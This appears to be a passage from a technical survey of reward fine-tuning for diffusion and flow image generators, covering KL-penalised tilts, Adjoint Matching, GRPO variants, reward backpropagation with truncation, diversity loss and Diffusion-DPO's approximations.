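Beltran-Velez and colleagues give a stronger test, because their target distribution has real samples. They train a classifier to tell photographs from the generator's images and use its log odds as the reward at λ = 1. If the classifier were perfect, this reward would be log(q/p), where q is the distribution of the photographs, and the tilt would be q. Fine-tuning with Adjoint Matching lowered the FID of the ImageNet generator SiT from 9.38 to 2.62 without guidance. The classifier works on features from a pretrained network, so the actual target is the smallest KL change to the base that makes these features match those of the photographs. Even so, fine-tuning with a KL penalty moved the model a long way towards a known target.

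### The case against memoryless noise

The infinite noise rate at the start causes problems when a run has only a few dozen steps. Guo, Sheng and colleagues argue in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching* (2026) that training then focuses heavily on very noisy states and passes the reward signal back poorly. A practical sampler has to clip the noise near t = T and take smaller steps. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) adds that the noise removed and the noise added don't quite balance in a stochastic sampler with finite steps, and the mismatch compounds over the run.

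Clipping also brings back some of the bias. In the Gaussian example, if the noise starts only where a_t = 0.05, full memoryless variance leaves a harmless correlation of 0.05 between x_T and x_0. A quarter of that variance leaves a correlation of 0.47, and the model then achieves only 78 per cent of the intended shift.

Guo and colleagues drop the noise and train the deterministic sampler directly, with a penalty on the change u in its velocity. With the usual quadratic penalty, the objective is

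E[r(x_0) − (1/(2λ)) ∫ ‖u(x_t, t)‖² dt].

In *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) optimise the same objective with VGG-Flow, which learns the gradient of the value function with a second network. They acknowledge that the objective's optimum isn't the tilt. Like the loss of the noise hypernetworks in the previous section, the penalty increases with how far each image moves but doesn't account for many images being crowded together.

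The difference is easy to compute when the base is N(0, 1) and the deterministic sampler leaves the noise unchanged. The cuts at 0.253 and 1.282 from the previous section separate A, B and C. At λ = 1, the penalty for moving a distance d is d²/2, so an image moves up whenever the gain in reward exceeds the penalty. The result is 12 per cent A, 30 per cent B and 58 per cent C, compared with 28, 38 and 34 per cent under the tilt. Variety within each kind also falls, because every image that changes kind stops at the boundary of its new kind.

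The evidence for the objection is mixed. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned SiT on HPSv2, starting from a score of 0.183. Training over all 50 steps reached 0.290 with the deterministic sampler and 0.279 with the stochastic one. Training over only the last ten steps reached 0.316 and 0.319, respectively, so shortening the backward pass helped more than removing the noise. On the text-to-image model FLUX.2-Klein-4B, keeping only the last step in the backward pass also cut the time per update from 345 seconds to 32.

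Other papers try to keep the memoryless property while reducing computation. *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) replaces the base dynamics with memoryless dynamics whose drift is linear, so propagating the gradient backward no longer requires derivatives of the network. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) argues for memoryless sampling paths over deterministic ones and varies the control penalty over time.

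### Which methods aim at a tilt

A KL penalty and clipping both hold the model back, but the penalty measures distance from the base, while clipping compares the model with its own previous version. The clipped loss uses the ratio of the two versions' step probabilities and stops rewarding a change once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Because the previous version is updated each time, clipping limits how fast the model changes but not how far from the base it can end up. If C's share can grow by a fifth per update, 13 updates are enough to take it from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

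DDPO (Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimisation) applies clipped policy gradients to the reward alone. Any distribution over the highest-reward images is optimal, and the base model matters only as a starting point. *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) lists DDPO with the KL-regularised methods, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues describe a KL penalty only for DPOK, a policy-gradient method from the same year as DDPO. The DPOK paper does not connect its penalty to the tilt, although the full path objective would have the tilt as its optimum under a memoryless sampler.

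The gradient can still prevent convergence to the tilt. Ou and colleagues' surrogate loss penalises each step only for its own departure from the base. Of the two noisy images from earlier sections, one is certain to become B and the other is equally likely to become A or C. At λ = 1, the tilt favours the second by a factor of 1.54. If the first step is trained on the finished image's reward but not on the later steps' penalties, the factor becomes 2.14, so training goes past the tilt.

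Flow-GRPO, which brought group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to flow models, also uses a KL penalty. According to *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026), the noise in this family of methods has size α√(t/(1 − t)), with α set by hand. The noise is memoryless at α = √2.

GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The loss in DRIFT (Liu et al.) shows that this division changes the target. The effective inverse temperature is the nominal value λ₀ divided by the current standard deviation of the rewards. As the images grow more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the KL penalty becomes weaker relative to the reward.

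If we treat the running example as a single step with a very large group, training can settle only at a tilt where λ times the standard deviation of reward under that tilt equals λ₀. For λ₀ = 1, this happens at λ ≈ 1.3. The product never exceeds about 1.27, so for larger λ₀ no tilt satisfies the condition, and training drifts until only C remains, even though the loss includes a KL penalty.

Trajectory-balance training takes another route. Its loss is zero when, on every path,

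p_θ(path) × Z = p(path) × exp(λ r(x_0)),

where Z is a learned constant. Summing over all the paths from one x_T gives Z = exp(V_T(x_T)). One constant can satisfy this for every x_T only if the sampler is memoryless or the model also learns the distribution of x_T. Otherwise the loss can't reach zero, and the result depends on which paths training uses.

Variance Minimisation Policy Optimisation (VMPO), the method of Ou and colleagues, minimises the variance of the log weights that a particle sampler would attach to each step, because the weights would all be equal if the model already made the tilted step. They prove that this variance is smallest when the model's step equals the base step reweighted by the exponential of λ times a reward for x_{t−1}, and that its gradient matches that of the KL objective when training uses the model's own samples. The proof covers one step at a time, and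 the whole run gives the tilt only if the intermediate reward is the soft value divided by λ and the initial noise needs no tilting.

| Method | What restrains the model | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| DDPO | clipping | highest-reward images |
| DPOK | KL to the base | the tilt, with memoryless noise and a gradient that counts later penalties |
| Flow-GRPO | clipping and KL to the base | a tilt whose λ depends on the spread of rewards, if one exists |
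| DanceGRPO, a related GRPO method | clipping, and KL only if the developer includes it | as for Flow-GRPO with KL, as for DDPO without |
| Trajectory balance | match to reweighted base paths | the tilt, with memoryless noise or a learned start |
| VMPO | match to reweighted base steps | steps reweighted by the intermediate reward |
| Adjoint Matching | KL to the base | the tilt, with memoryless noise |

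### Why a correct objective still loses kinds of image

Maximising J is the same as minimising KL(q ‖ p_λ), where q is the model's distribution. This divergence averages over the model's own images, so it penalises images that the tilt makes rare much more than omissions. In the running example at λ = 1, a model that never produces A but keeps B and C in the right proportions has a divergence of 0.33 nats, although it omits 28 per cent of the target. Omitting a kind of image that makes up 1 per cent of the target gives a divergence of 0.01 nats. The reverse divergence, KL(p_λ ‖ q), would be infinite in both cases, but computing it requires samples from the tilt.

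The perfect optimum still contains A, so training must be what removes it. Suppose the model stores the log odds of the three kinds directly. When A has fallen to 10 per cent, the gradient raising its log odds is 0.11. At 0.1 per cent it is 0.006, about 19 times smaller, because the gradient weights each kind by how often the model produces it. At that share, A appears in about one in 42 groups of 24 images. A network that shares its weights across kinds can lose A faster, since an update that improves C also changes A.

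Training on images that don't come from the current model would avoid this. Ou and colleagues prove that their variance loss has the same optimum for any sampling distribution that covers the same images, so using base-model samples could keep A in the training data. But their algorithm samples from the current model. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues explain that related losses which reweight paths to imitate the optimal process are difficult to use because the variance of the weights grows exponentially with the dimension.

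### How much diversity the methods lose

Recent experiments have measured the loss of diversity for several methods with HPSv2 as the training reward. The table's last column gives the tuned model's diversity as a share of the base model's. The first five rows use DreamSim features and the last uses LPIPS, so only rows for the same generator are comparable.

| Method | Generator | HPSv2, base → tuned | Diversity kept |
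|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.237 → 0.268 | 73% |
| VMPO, return-to-go reward | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.237 → 0.272 | 84% |
| VMPO, difference reward | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.237 → 0.282 | 66% |
| Adjoint Matching | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.280 → 0.359 | 63% |
| VGG-Flow | Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.280 → 0.386 | 82% |
| Deterministic Adjoint Matching, last step only | FLUX.2-Klein-4B | 0.290 → 0.413 | 89% |

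Having the tilt as its optimum gives a method little advantage when training stops long before reaching it. Adjoint Matching has this optimum and VGG-Flow does not, yet on Stable Diffusion 3, VGG-Flow reached a higher reward and kept more diversity after the same 400 updates. With the Aesthetic Score as the reward, the two kept nearly the same diversity, 97 and 96 per cent, and VGG-Flow again scored higher, 8.24 against 6.87.

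Tuned images can also stay far apart on average while covering little of the base model's range. Guo and colleagues measured this coverage with recall. The deterministic method in the last row kept 89 per cent of the LPIPS distance, but its recall was only 0.129. DRaFT-1's recall was 0.010. A tilt also loses part of the base model's range, and none of these experiments computed the exact tilt for comparison.

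Attempts to restore diversity often change the target distribution. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) criticises earlier GRPO methods for pursuing efficiency and overlooking mode collapse. Liu and colleagues describe its remedy as grouping similar images and penalising KL divergence more strongly in the early steps. These unequal penalties no longer sum to a KL divergence between paths, so the optimum is not the tilt for any single λ.

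Liu and colleagues' method, DRIFT, adds noise to the prompt's embedding, trains on a subset of images with similar rewards, and gives a bonus for diversity within the group. They report 4 to 81 per cent more diversity than competing methods at equal alignment. They also claim that the bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it rewards only the change in diversity from one step to the next. But when they sum the bonus over a run, a multiple of the finished group's diversity remains, which is the plain diversity reward they set out to avoid. The gain in diversity may be worth having, but the bonus changes the reward and therefore the tilt.

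## What does direct reward backpropagation converge to without a KL penalty?

Most learned rewards are neural networks, so they are differentiable with respect to the image. Each denoising step is differentiable with respect to the generator's weights, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights. A developer can run the sampler, score the finished image and update the weights to raise the score, without a policy gradient or a value estimate. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023, work this way.

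### Differentiating through the denoising chain

Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. It maximises the average reward over prompts and initial noises, and nothing else. Because the same weights θ act at every step, the gradient is a sum with one term per step:

∇_θ r(x_0) = Σ_t (∂x_{t−1}/∂θ)ᵀ (∂x_0/∂x_{t−1})ᵀ ∇r(x_0).

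The first factor is the direct effect of the weights on the output of step t, and the second carries the reward gradient back from the finished image to that output.

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which introduced AlignProp, estimates that storing everything this sum needs takes about a terabyte of memory for 50 steps of Stable Diffusion. Both papers use the same two remedies. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so about 800,000 parameters are trained instead of 800 million. Gradient checkpointing stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Together they reduce memory use to about 15 gigabytes.

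The methods differ in how many terms of the sum they keep. DRaFT-K keeps the last K, so DRaFT-1 differentiates only the final step. DRaFT-LV also adds fresh noise to the finished image a few times, denoises each copy in one step and sums the gradients to reduce variance. AlignProp draws K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed ReFL. It stops the sampler at a random point in the last ten of 40 steps, predicts the clean image from there and differentiates only that prediction.

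These methods are fast. DRaFT raised the Aesthetic Score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, the policy-gradient method from the previous section. AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score for which DDPO needed about 23 hours. The 2025 survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* attributes this advantage to the more direct use of gradient information.

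### The optimum of the average reward

The average reward E_q[r] is linear in the output distribution q. In the running example, moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises it by 0.02, whether A makes up 60 per cent of the images or 1 per cent. The KL-penalised objective J subtracts a penalty whose slope grows without limit as A's share approaches zero. Beyond the tilted distribution, removing more of A raises this penalty by more than it raises the average reward.

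Without the penalty, the maximisers are exactly the distributions that put all their probability on the highest-reward images the model can produce. In the running example this is (0, 0, 1). The learning rate affects how quickly training gets there, or whether it gets there at all, but it doesn't appear in the objective and can't move the optimum. (Backpropagation would need a smoothed version of this reward, which jumps between kinds.)

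This optimum resembles the tilt at infinite λ but differs from it in two ways. The infinite-λ tilt keeps equally rewarded best images in the proportions they had in the base model. With reward-only training, every mixture of those images has the same average reward, so a generator that makes a single picture scores as well as one that makes several kinds. Reward-only training also isn't limited to images that the base model can produce, so it can find images that exploit the reward model. When Clark and colleagues trained too long on a reward for images that compress badly, they got harsh textures and an octopus with more than eight arms.

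Clark and colleagues regard collapse to one image as a form of reward hacking, which points to deficiencies in existing rewards. Better rewards would help with the octopus but not with the loss of variety, because even a reward that matched human taste perfectly would have its optimum at (0, 0, 1) if people liked C best.

ReFL is a partial exception. Xu and colleagues add the original pre-training loss on real captioned images, to avoid rapid overfitting. That loss is a weighted relative of the reverse divergence KL(p‖q), which becomes infinite if the model drops a kind of image entirely. If it were exactly KL(p‖q)/λ, with p the base, the optimum would be

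q(x_0) = p(x_0) / (λ(ν − r(x_0))),

where the constant ν makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 1 the running example gives 27 per cent A, 25 per cent B and 48 per cent C, compared with 28, 38 and 34 under the tilt. All three kinds survive, but the weighting isn't exponential.

### Stopping early

The objective's optimum is a collapsed model, so practitioners stop training before reaching it. Whether the resulting model is close to the reward-tilted distribution depends on the training trajectory.

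The model would remain a reward-tilted version of the base throughout training if each update found the distribution q that maximises E_q[r] − (1/h) KL(q ‖ q_old), where q_old is the model before the update. By the identity in the first section, this update multiplies q_old by exp(h r) and renormalises it. After n updates the model is the base multiplied by exp(nh r) and renormalised, which is the tilt at λ = nh, so stopping early selects a smaller λ.

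Ordinary gradient steps are steepest with respect to distance in the weights, so they follow a different path from the tilted distributions. Take a one-step generator x_0 = m + s x_T, where x_T ~ N(0, 1) and the weights start at m = 0 and s = 1, which gives the base N(0, 1). Let the reward be r = x_0 − x_0²/2, which peaks at x_0 = 1. The average gradient is 1 − m for m and −s for s, so with small steps, after training time τ, m = 1 − e^(−τ) and s = e^(−τ). The base tilted by e^(λr) has mean λ/(1 + λ) and variance 1/(1 + λ). When the generator reaches the same mean, its variance is 1/(1 + λ)², which is smaller than the tilt's for any λ > 0.

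| Training time τ | Mean | Variance | λ of the tilt with this mean | λ of the tilt with this variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 3 | 15 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |

A model stopped between the two ends doesn't match any tilt, because it is too narrow for how far its mean has moved. At τ = 0.69, the stopped model has an average reward of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25, while the tilt with the same average reward has a variance of 0.37. The mismatch here is modest, since the stopped model's KL divergence from the base is 0.44 nats and the tilt's is 0.39. In a real network, the size of the mismatch is unknown and depends on the optimiser and on how the network is parameterised.

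### Small updates and mixing back

Low-rank updates restrict which distributions the model can reach, but they don't add a preference for variety among them. Clark and colleagues saw collapse in models they trained with LoRA. They also used weight decay, which pulls the added matrices towards zero and hence the model towards the base. Like the weight decay penalty, the KL divergence from the base is quadratic in the weights for small changes, but its coefficients differ greatly between directions. Weight decay penalizes all directions equally, so it would match a KL penalty only if every weight had the same effect on the images.

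After training, multiplying the LoRA matrices by a factor below 1 gives a model between the base and the tuned one. Clark and colleagues used a factor of 0.75 for their model that combined three rewards. They also compared scaling with early stopping and a form of KL penalty by training on HPSv2 and testing on PickScore, a reward not used in training. Scaling gave a better trade-off than either alternative. This shows that scaling limits overfitting to one reward model, but not whether it preserves variety, because both rewards score images one at a time.

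Scaling the weight changes by a factor a would correspond to a tilt if the tuned model were already the tilt at λ and the network's output changed in proportion to a. The scaled model would then follow a weighted average of the base and tuned models' scores. For clean images, this average is the score of the tilt at aλ, but at higher noise the sampler would still make the same error as guidance. Reward-only training doesn't satisfy the first condition. In the Gaussian example, halving the weight changes of the fully collapsed model gives a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the same as the third row of the table. Mixing back and early stopping produce the same family of models in this example and miss the tilt by the same amount.

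### Does truncation prevent collapse?

Prabhudesai and colleagues found that backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs. They introduced random truncation to prevent this, and later work treats it as established. *Text2Stereo* (2025), which fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to make stereo image pairs, describes truncation as a way to adapt the network while avoiding mode collapse.

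The gradient gives no reason to expect truncation to prevent collapse. Truncation deletes terms from the sum, but each remaining term still moves the weights to raise the reward, and none pushes images apart. If all of a model's images sit at a smooth peak of the reward, ∇r = 0 and every term vanishes, so the collapsed model is a stationary point with or without truncation. Random truncation keeps the term k steps from the end with a probability of about 1 − k/50, which gives the early, noisy steps less weight on average. Dividing each term by its probability would restore the full gradient in expectation. AlignProp's update doesn't do this, so it changes the path of training but adds no new endpoint.

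The experimental results are consistent with this. Clark and colleagues trained truncated and untruncated versions on 45 animal prompts and report that the images first improved and eventually became very similar to each other. Randomly switching off up to 95 per cent of the aesthetic model's units didn't prevent this. A bonus for dissimilar images in a batch increased variety but lowered the aesthetic score and made the images overly stylised. DRaFT-1, the most heavily truncated version, also had the lowest diversity in the previous section's Adjoint Matching comparison.

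Truncation seems to fix a different problem. Clark and colleagues found that the gradient's norm explodes as K grows, and that beyond K = 30 its direction is nearly perpendicular to the DRaFT-1 gradient. Clipping the gradient to a very small norm helped DRaFT-50 a great deal and made almost no difference to DRaFT-1. So the collapse within two epochs may be largely due to oversized, erratic updates. In that case, truncation would slow the approach to the collapsed optimum, but the optimum would still be there.

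Papers also disagree about which truncation works best. The table gives HPSv2 scores after training on HPSv2. The AlignProp paper reports its scores at ten times this scale.

| Steps differentiated | DRaFT, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | AlignProp, Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1 | 0.347 | 0.291 |
| 5 | 0.350 | not reported |
| 10 | 0.343 | 0.314 |
| 30 | 0.312 | not reported |
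| 50 | 0.303 | not reported |
| random, 0 to 50 | not reported | 0.330 |

The reward falls as K grows beyond 5 in one column but rises with K in the other. Xu and colleagues found that training on the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad images, although Clark and colleagues found the same setting slightly better than ReFL. The one-step runs gained 0.077 in one paper and 0.017 in the other, so differences in tuning or training length probably matter more here than K does. None of these scores measures diversity.

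Truncated training can still change the whole image because all sampling steps share the same weights. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights only in the last few steps, the images barely changed. Substantial changes required using the tuned weights for at least 10 to 20 steps. If each step had its own weights, DRaFT-1 would have kept the base model's layouts, since no gradient would reach the steps that determine layout.

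### What the 2023 papers measured

The original evaluations mostly measured reward and image quality. With HPSv2 as the reward, people preferred AlignProp's image quality to the base model's in 79 per cent of comparisons and to DDPO's in 82 per cent. Judges saw two images per method, which is too few to reveal a loss of variety. Prabhudesai and colleagues list over-optimisation of imperfect rewards as a limitation, though.

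Clark and colleagues also trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore and tested it on HPSv2. Its HPSv2 score rose from 0.270 to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 itself. Part of the improvement therefore carries over to another model of human preferences, but much of it is specific to the training reward. They also found that tuned models drew detailed images even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

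### A later comparison

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of variety directly in *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization*. Their method, DAV, alternates between two stages. The first searches for good images with the current model, choosing among several candidates at each denoising step much as SVDD does. The second trains the model to raise the probability of the sampling paths the search found.

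All the models started from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and trained on the Aesthetic Score with 40 animal prompts. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Diversity is the mean LPIPS distance across all images. No method optimised ImageReward, so it serves as a check on over-optimisation. TDPO is a policy-gradient method designed to limit over-optimisation, and DAS is the particle sampler described earlier, which does not change the model's weights.

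| Method | Aesthetic Score | LPIPS diversity | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| DDPO | 6.83 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| TDPO | 6.78 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| DRaFT | 7.22 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAV | 8.04 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| DAV with a KL penalty | 6.99 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| DAS | 7.22 | 0.65 | 1.07 |

DRaFT lost 29 per cent of the base model's diversity and DDPO 26 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. Neither objective contains a KL penalty, so similar losses are unsurprising even though only DRaFT uses reward gradients. The table favours both methods, because Lee, Kim and colleagues took their results from the last checkpoint before over-optimisation set in, which amounts to early stopping. Even at that checkpoint, DRaFT's images had repetitive backgrounds. DAS reached the same Aesthetic Score as DRaFT, 7.22, with no loss of LPIPS, so that score didn't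 require DRaFT's loss of variety. However, the diversity measure includes distances between images for different prompts, so a model that made one fixed picture per animal would still score well above zero.

Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute collapse under policy gradients to the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence, and over-optimisation under backpropagation to brittle reward gradients. Both may contribute, but the linear objective alone would be enough to cause collapse. DAV also collapses in the limit, because each search tilts the current model, not the base. If both stages were exact and the method gave every denoising step equal credit, k rounds would produce the tilt at k times the λ of a single round. At λ = 1 per round, the running example would have 34 per cent C after one round, 86 per cent after three and nearly 100 per cent after ten.

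With a KL penalty, the model stays tied to the base and can converge. If we treat the process as a single step with exact updates, it converges to the base tilted by a multiple of exp(λr) instead of a multiple of r. This change of reward favours the very best images more strongly.

### Adding a path penalty to the same gradients

The two-weight generator shows what a KL penalty changes. Subtracting (1/λ) KL(q ‖ p) from the average reward changes the average gradients to

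1 − m − m/λ and −s − (s − 1/s)/λ.

The term 1/(λs) grows without limit as s shrinks, so the model can no longer collapse. Both gradients vanish at m = λ/(1 + λ) and s² = 1/(1 + λ), which are exactly the mean and variance of the reward-tilted distribution. Training longer now helps, and the only reason to stop early is to save computation.

The same contrast holds at each step of a real sampler. In the regression formula of Lee and colleagues, the penalty pulls the model back towards the base model's score, which balances the estimated gradient of the soft value. Without this pull, reward-only training can settle only where the estimated gradient is zero.

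Whether the penalised method reaches the tilt depends on three details. First, the penalty requires the memoryless noise described in the previous section, but DRaFT and AlignProp use a deterministic sampler. Clark and colleagues found that DDPM, which has such noise, worked about as well as the deterministic sampler, but switching AlignProp to stochastic sampling lowered its HPSv2 score from 0.330 to 0.297.

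Second, truncation now changes the optimum. If the network could set each step independently, only the penalty would act on the steps before the last K, so they would return to the base model. The last K steps would tilt the outcomes of whatever noisy images they received. If the kind of image is already settled when those steps begin, the running example stays at 60, 30 and 10 per cent for every λ. In practice the steps share weights, which makes this result approximate but does not correct the problem. Two later methods, Residual ∇-DB and SQDF, keep the penalty and avoid backpropagating through the long chain by differentiating the reward of a clean image predicted one step ahead. Lee and colleagues point out that this brings back the bias of the plug-in estimate at high noise.

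Third, the penalty has to cover the whole denoising path. Clark and colleagues found a KL penalty less effective than scaling, but their penalty was a squared difference between the tuned and original noise predictions at the last denoising step only. It left the steps that determine the layout unpenalised, so their result is weak evidence about a penalty on the full path.

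## What distribution does DPO train an image generator towards?

The methods so far need a reward model already trained on human choices. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no reward model and trains the generator directly on those choices, which are pairs of images for the same prompt with the preferred one labelled. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method for language models. According to *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3, HunyuanVideo and other large image and video models were trained with DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback after pretraining.

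### From choices to the tilt

Write S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), so that the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring image a to image b is S(r(a) − r(b)). Solving the definition of the tilt for the reward gives

r(x_0) = (1/λ) [log(p_λ(x_0) / p(x_0)) + log Z_λ].

In a difference of two rewards Z_λ cancels, so the tilt itself predicts the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = S((1/λ) [log(p_λ(a)/p(a)) − log(p_λ(b)/p(b))]).

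DPO puts the distribution q of the model in training in place of p_λ and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With x^w for the preferred image and x^l for the other, it minimises

−E log S((1/λ) [log(q(x^w)/p(x^w)) − log(q(x^l)/p(x^l))]).

For any one pair, the expected loss is smallest when the predicted probability that an image is preferred equals the share of people who choose it. The tilted distribution p(x_0) exp(λ r(x_0)) / Z_λ achieves this for every pair at once. It is the only distribution that does, because matching every pair fixes log(q/p) up to a constant, and the probabilities must add up to one. It is therefore the optimum with unlimited data. Papers on DPO write β for 1/λ, so their optimum is proportional to p(x_0) exp(r(x_0)/β), where β is the temperature.

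In the running example at β = 1, people choose C over A 88 per cent of the time. The tilt multiplies A's base probability by 0.464 and C's by 3.430, so the model predicts that C beats A with probability 3.430 / (3.430 + 0.464) = 0.88, which matches people's choices.

The DPO loss has no KL term. The base model affects the loss only through the ratios, and λ determines how far a ratio must move to fit a given preference.

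### What the derivation needs

The derivation assumes exact likelihoods, pairs that cover everything the base model can produce, enough labels to determine the choice probabilities, and a single judge whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. None of these assumptions holds exactly for image generators.

If no pair contains a C, the loss fixes the odds between A and B, but C's probability can take almost any value. With few labels, the optimum can collapse. Suppose annotators compare an A with a C five times. There is a 53 per cent chance that C wins all five, and the loss then keeps falling as C's odds over A grow without limit. When each pair has a single label, every observed preference is unanimous, and only early stopping or the network's tendency to treat similar images alike keeps the odds from growing this way. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference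 Optimisation* (2024) reports the same concern from Azar and colleagues, who found that DPO can converge to deterministic choices.

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that holds each log ratio near a finite value. Its optimum is also a tilt of the base distribution, but with a different reward. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write it as the base times exp(λ × win rate), where the win rate is an image's probability of beating a random image from the comparison pool. If the pool is the base distribution, the running example at λ = 1 gives only 13 per cent C, compared with 34 under DPO. IPO doesn't solve the coverage problem, though. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the squared loss constrains only the ratio between the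 probabilities of a pair's two members, so with too few pairs many distributions fit equally well.

### Denoising errors in place of likelihoods

A diffusion model gives no usable likelihood for a finished image, because computing one would require summing over every sampling path that ends at that image. Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023) avoids this computation in four steps, which *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) and *PopAlign* (2024) describe.

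1. Attach the reward to the whole path x_0, …, x_T, whose likelihood ratio is a product of ratios of single steps.
2. Average the log ratio over paths that end at the labelled image. The correct paths are those of the model in training, and Diffusion-DPO substitutes noisy versions of the image from the ordinary noising process.
3. Use Jensen's inequality to move the average over noise levels outside −log S, which gives an upper bound that needs only one random noise level per update.
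4. Write each step's log ratio as a difference of squared denoising errors, and replace its weight, which depends on the noise level, by a constant.

The resulting loss is

−E log S(−κ [Δ(x_t^w) − Δ(x_t^l)]), with Δ(x_t) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t)‖² − ‖ε − ε_ref(x_t)‖²,

where ε is the added noise, ε_θ and ε_ref are the predictions of the trained and original networks, and κ stands for T/λ times the weight. Training improves the denoising of preferred images and worsens that of rejected ones, relative to the original network.

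The tilt is still an optimum after step 2. If the base exactly reverses the noising process, the tilt with its corrected score does too, and the average log ratio equals log(p_λ/p). But the tilt is no longer the only optimum. Likelihoods must sum to one over all images, but a network can denoise every image worse by the same amount without changing the loss, because the loss only compares the two images in a pair.

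Step 3 moves the optimum further. In the exact loss, the noise levels jointly account for a preference and may contribute unequally, but after Jensen's inequality each level has to account for the whole preference by itself. In the Gaussian example, let the base be N(0, 1), let r = x_0, and take a noising process with a_t = e^(−t) and t uniform between 0 and 3. The tilt shifts the score by λa_t. If both images in a pair receive the same noise, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* recommends for reducing variance, a shift of λ/(6a_t) minimizes the bound. This shift is six times too small for clean images and 67 times too large at the noisiest level. A sampler with memoryless noise still ends at the correct mean λ because the errors cancel, but a deterministic sampler ends at a mean of 3.2λ.

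Step 4 removes the connection to λ. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives 2,500 as a typical κ and reports that existing methods need learning rates around 10⁻⁸ and gradient clipping to stay stable at that value. Such a run probably ends well before any optimum, so how far the model moves from the base may depend more on the run's length than on κ.

*Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Kawata, Oko and colleagues, 2025) tested the approximation on a two-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, where the point nearer the right-hand centre is always preferred. The table gives the exact DPO loss, the quantity Diffusion-DPO minimises, and the average distance of the samples from the preferred centre.

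| Method | Exact DPO loss | Diffusion-DPO's bound | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.346 | not reported | 3.256 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 50 iterations, no regularisation | 0.340 | 0.311 | 3.011 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 200 iterations, regularised | 0.343 | 0.337 | 3.303 |
| Kawata and colleagues | 0.328 | not applicable | 2.022 |

The upper bound of 0.311 is invalid because it is below 0.340, the quantity it should bound. The substitution in step 2 is a likely cause, because a network can denoise rejected points badly without generating them much less often.

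### The starting noise

Path-based fine-tuning does not produce the reward-tilted distribution when the finished image depends on its initial noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove this bias with a memoryless schedule, which makes the two independent. Diffusion-DPO's derivation avoids the bias because its training paths come from the noising process, which erases the image by x_T. In the Gaussian example, the deterministic sampler overshoots because of the bound in step 3, not because of this bias.

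The bias can return in derivations that use the sampler's own paths. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) splits the reward of an image into the expected reward of its initial noise and the change in expected reward at each step, then drops the first part as constant. That part is constant only with memoryless noise. In the earlier sampler, 60 per cent of initial noises always lead to A and the rest lead to B or C at odds of 3 to 1, so the expected reward is 0 for the first group and 1.25 for the second. When a B image beats an A image, the initial noise accounts for 1.25 of the difference in reward and the denoising steps for −0.25. Dropping the first part trains the steps to account for a difference of +1 instead.

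### Pairs from other models

If likelihoods are exact and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on where the preference pairs come from, as long as they cover the base distribution. Chen and colleagues call this invariance fragile because it depends on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Rafailov and colleagues assume that the pairs come from the reference model.

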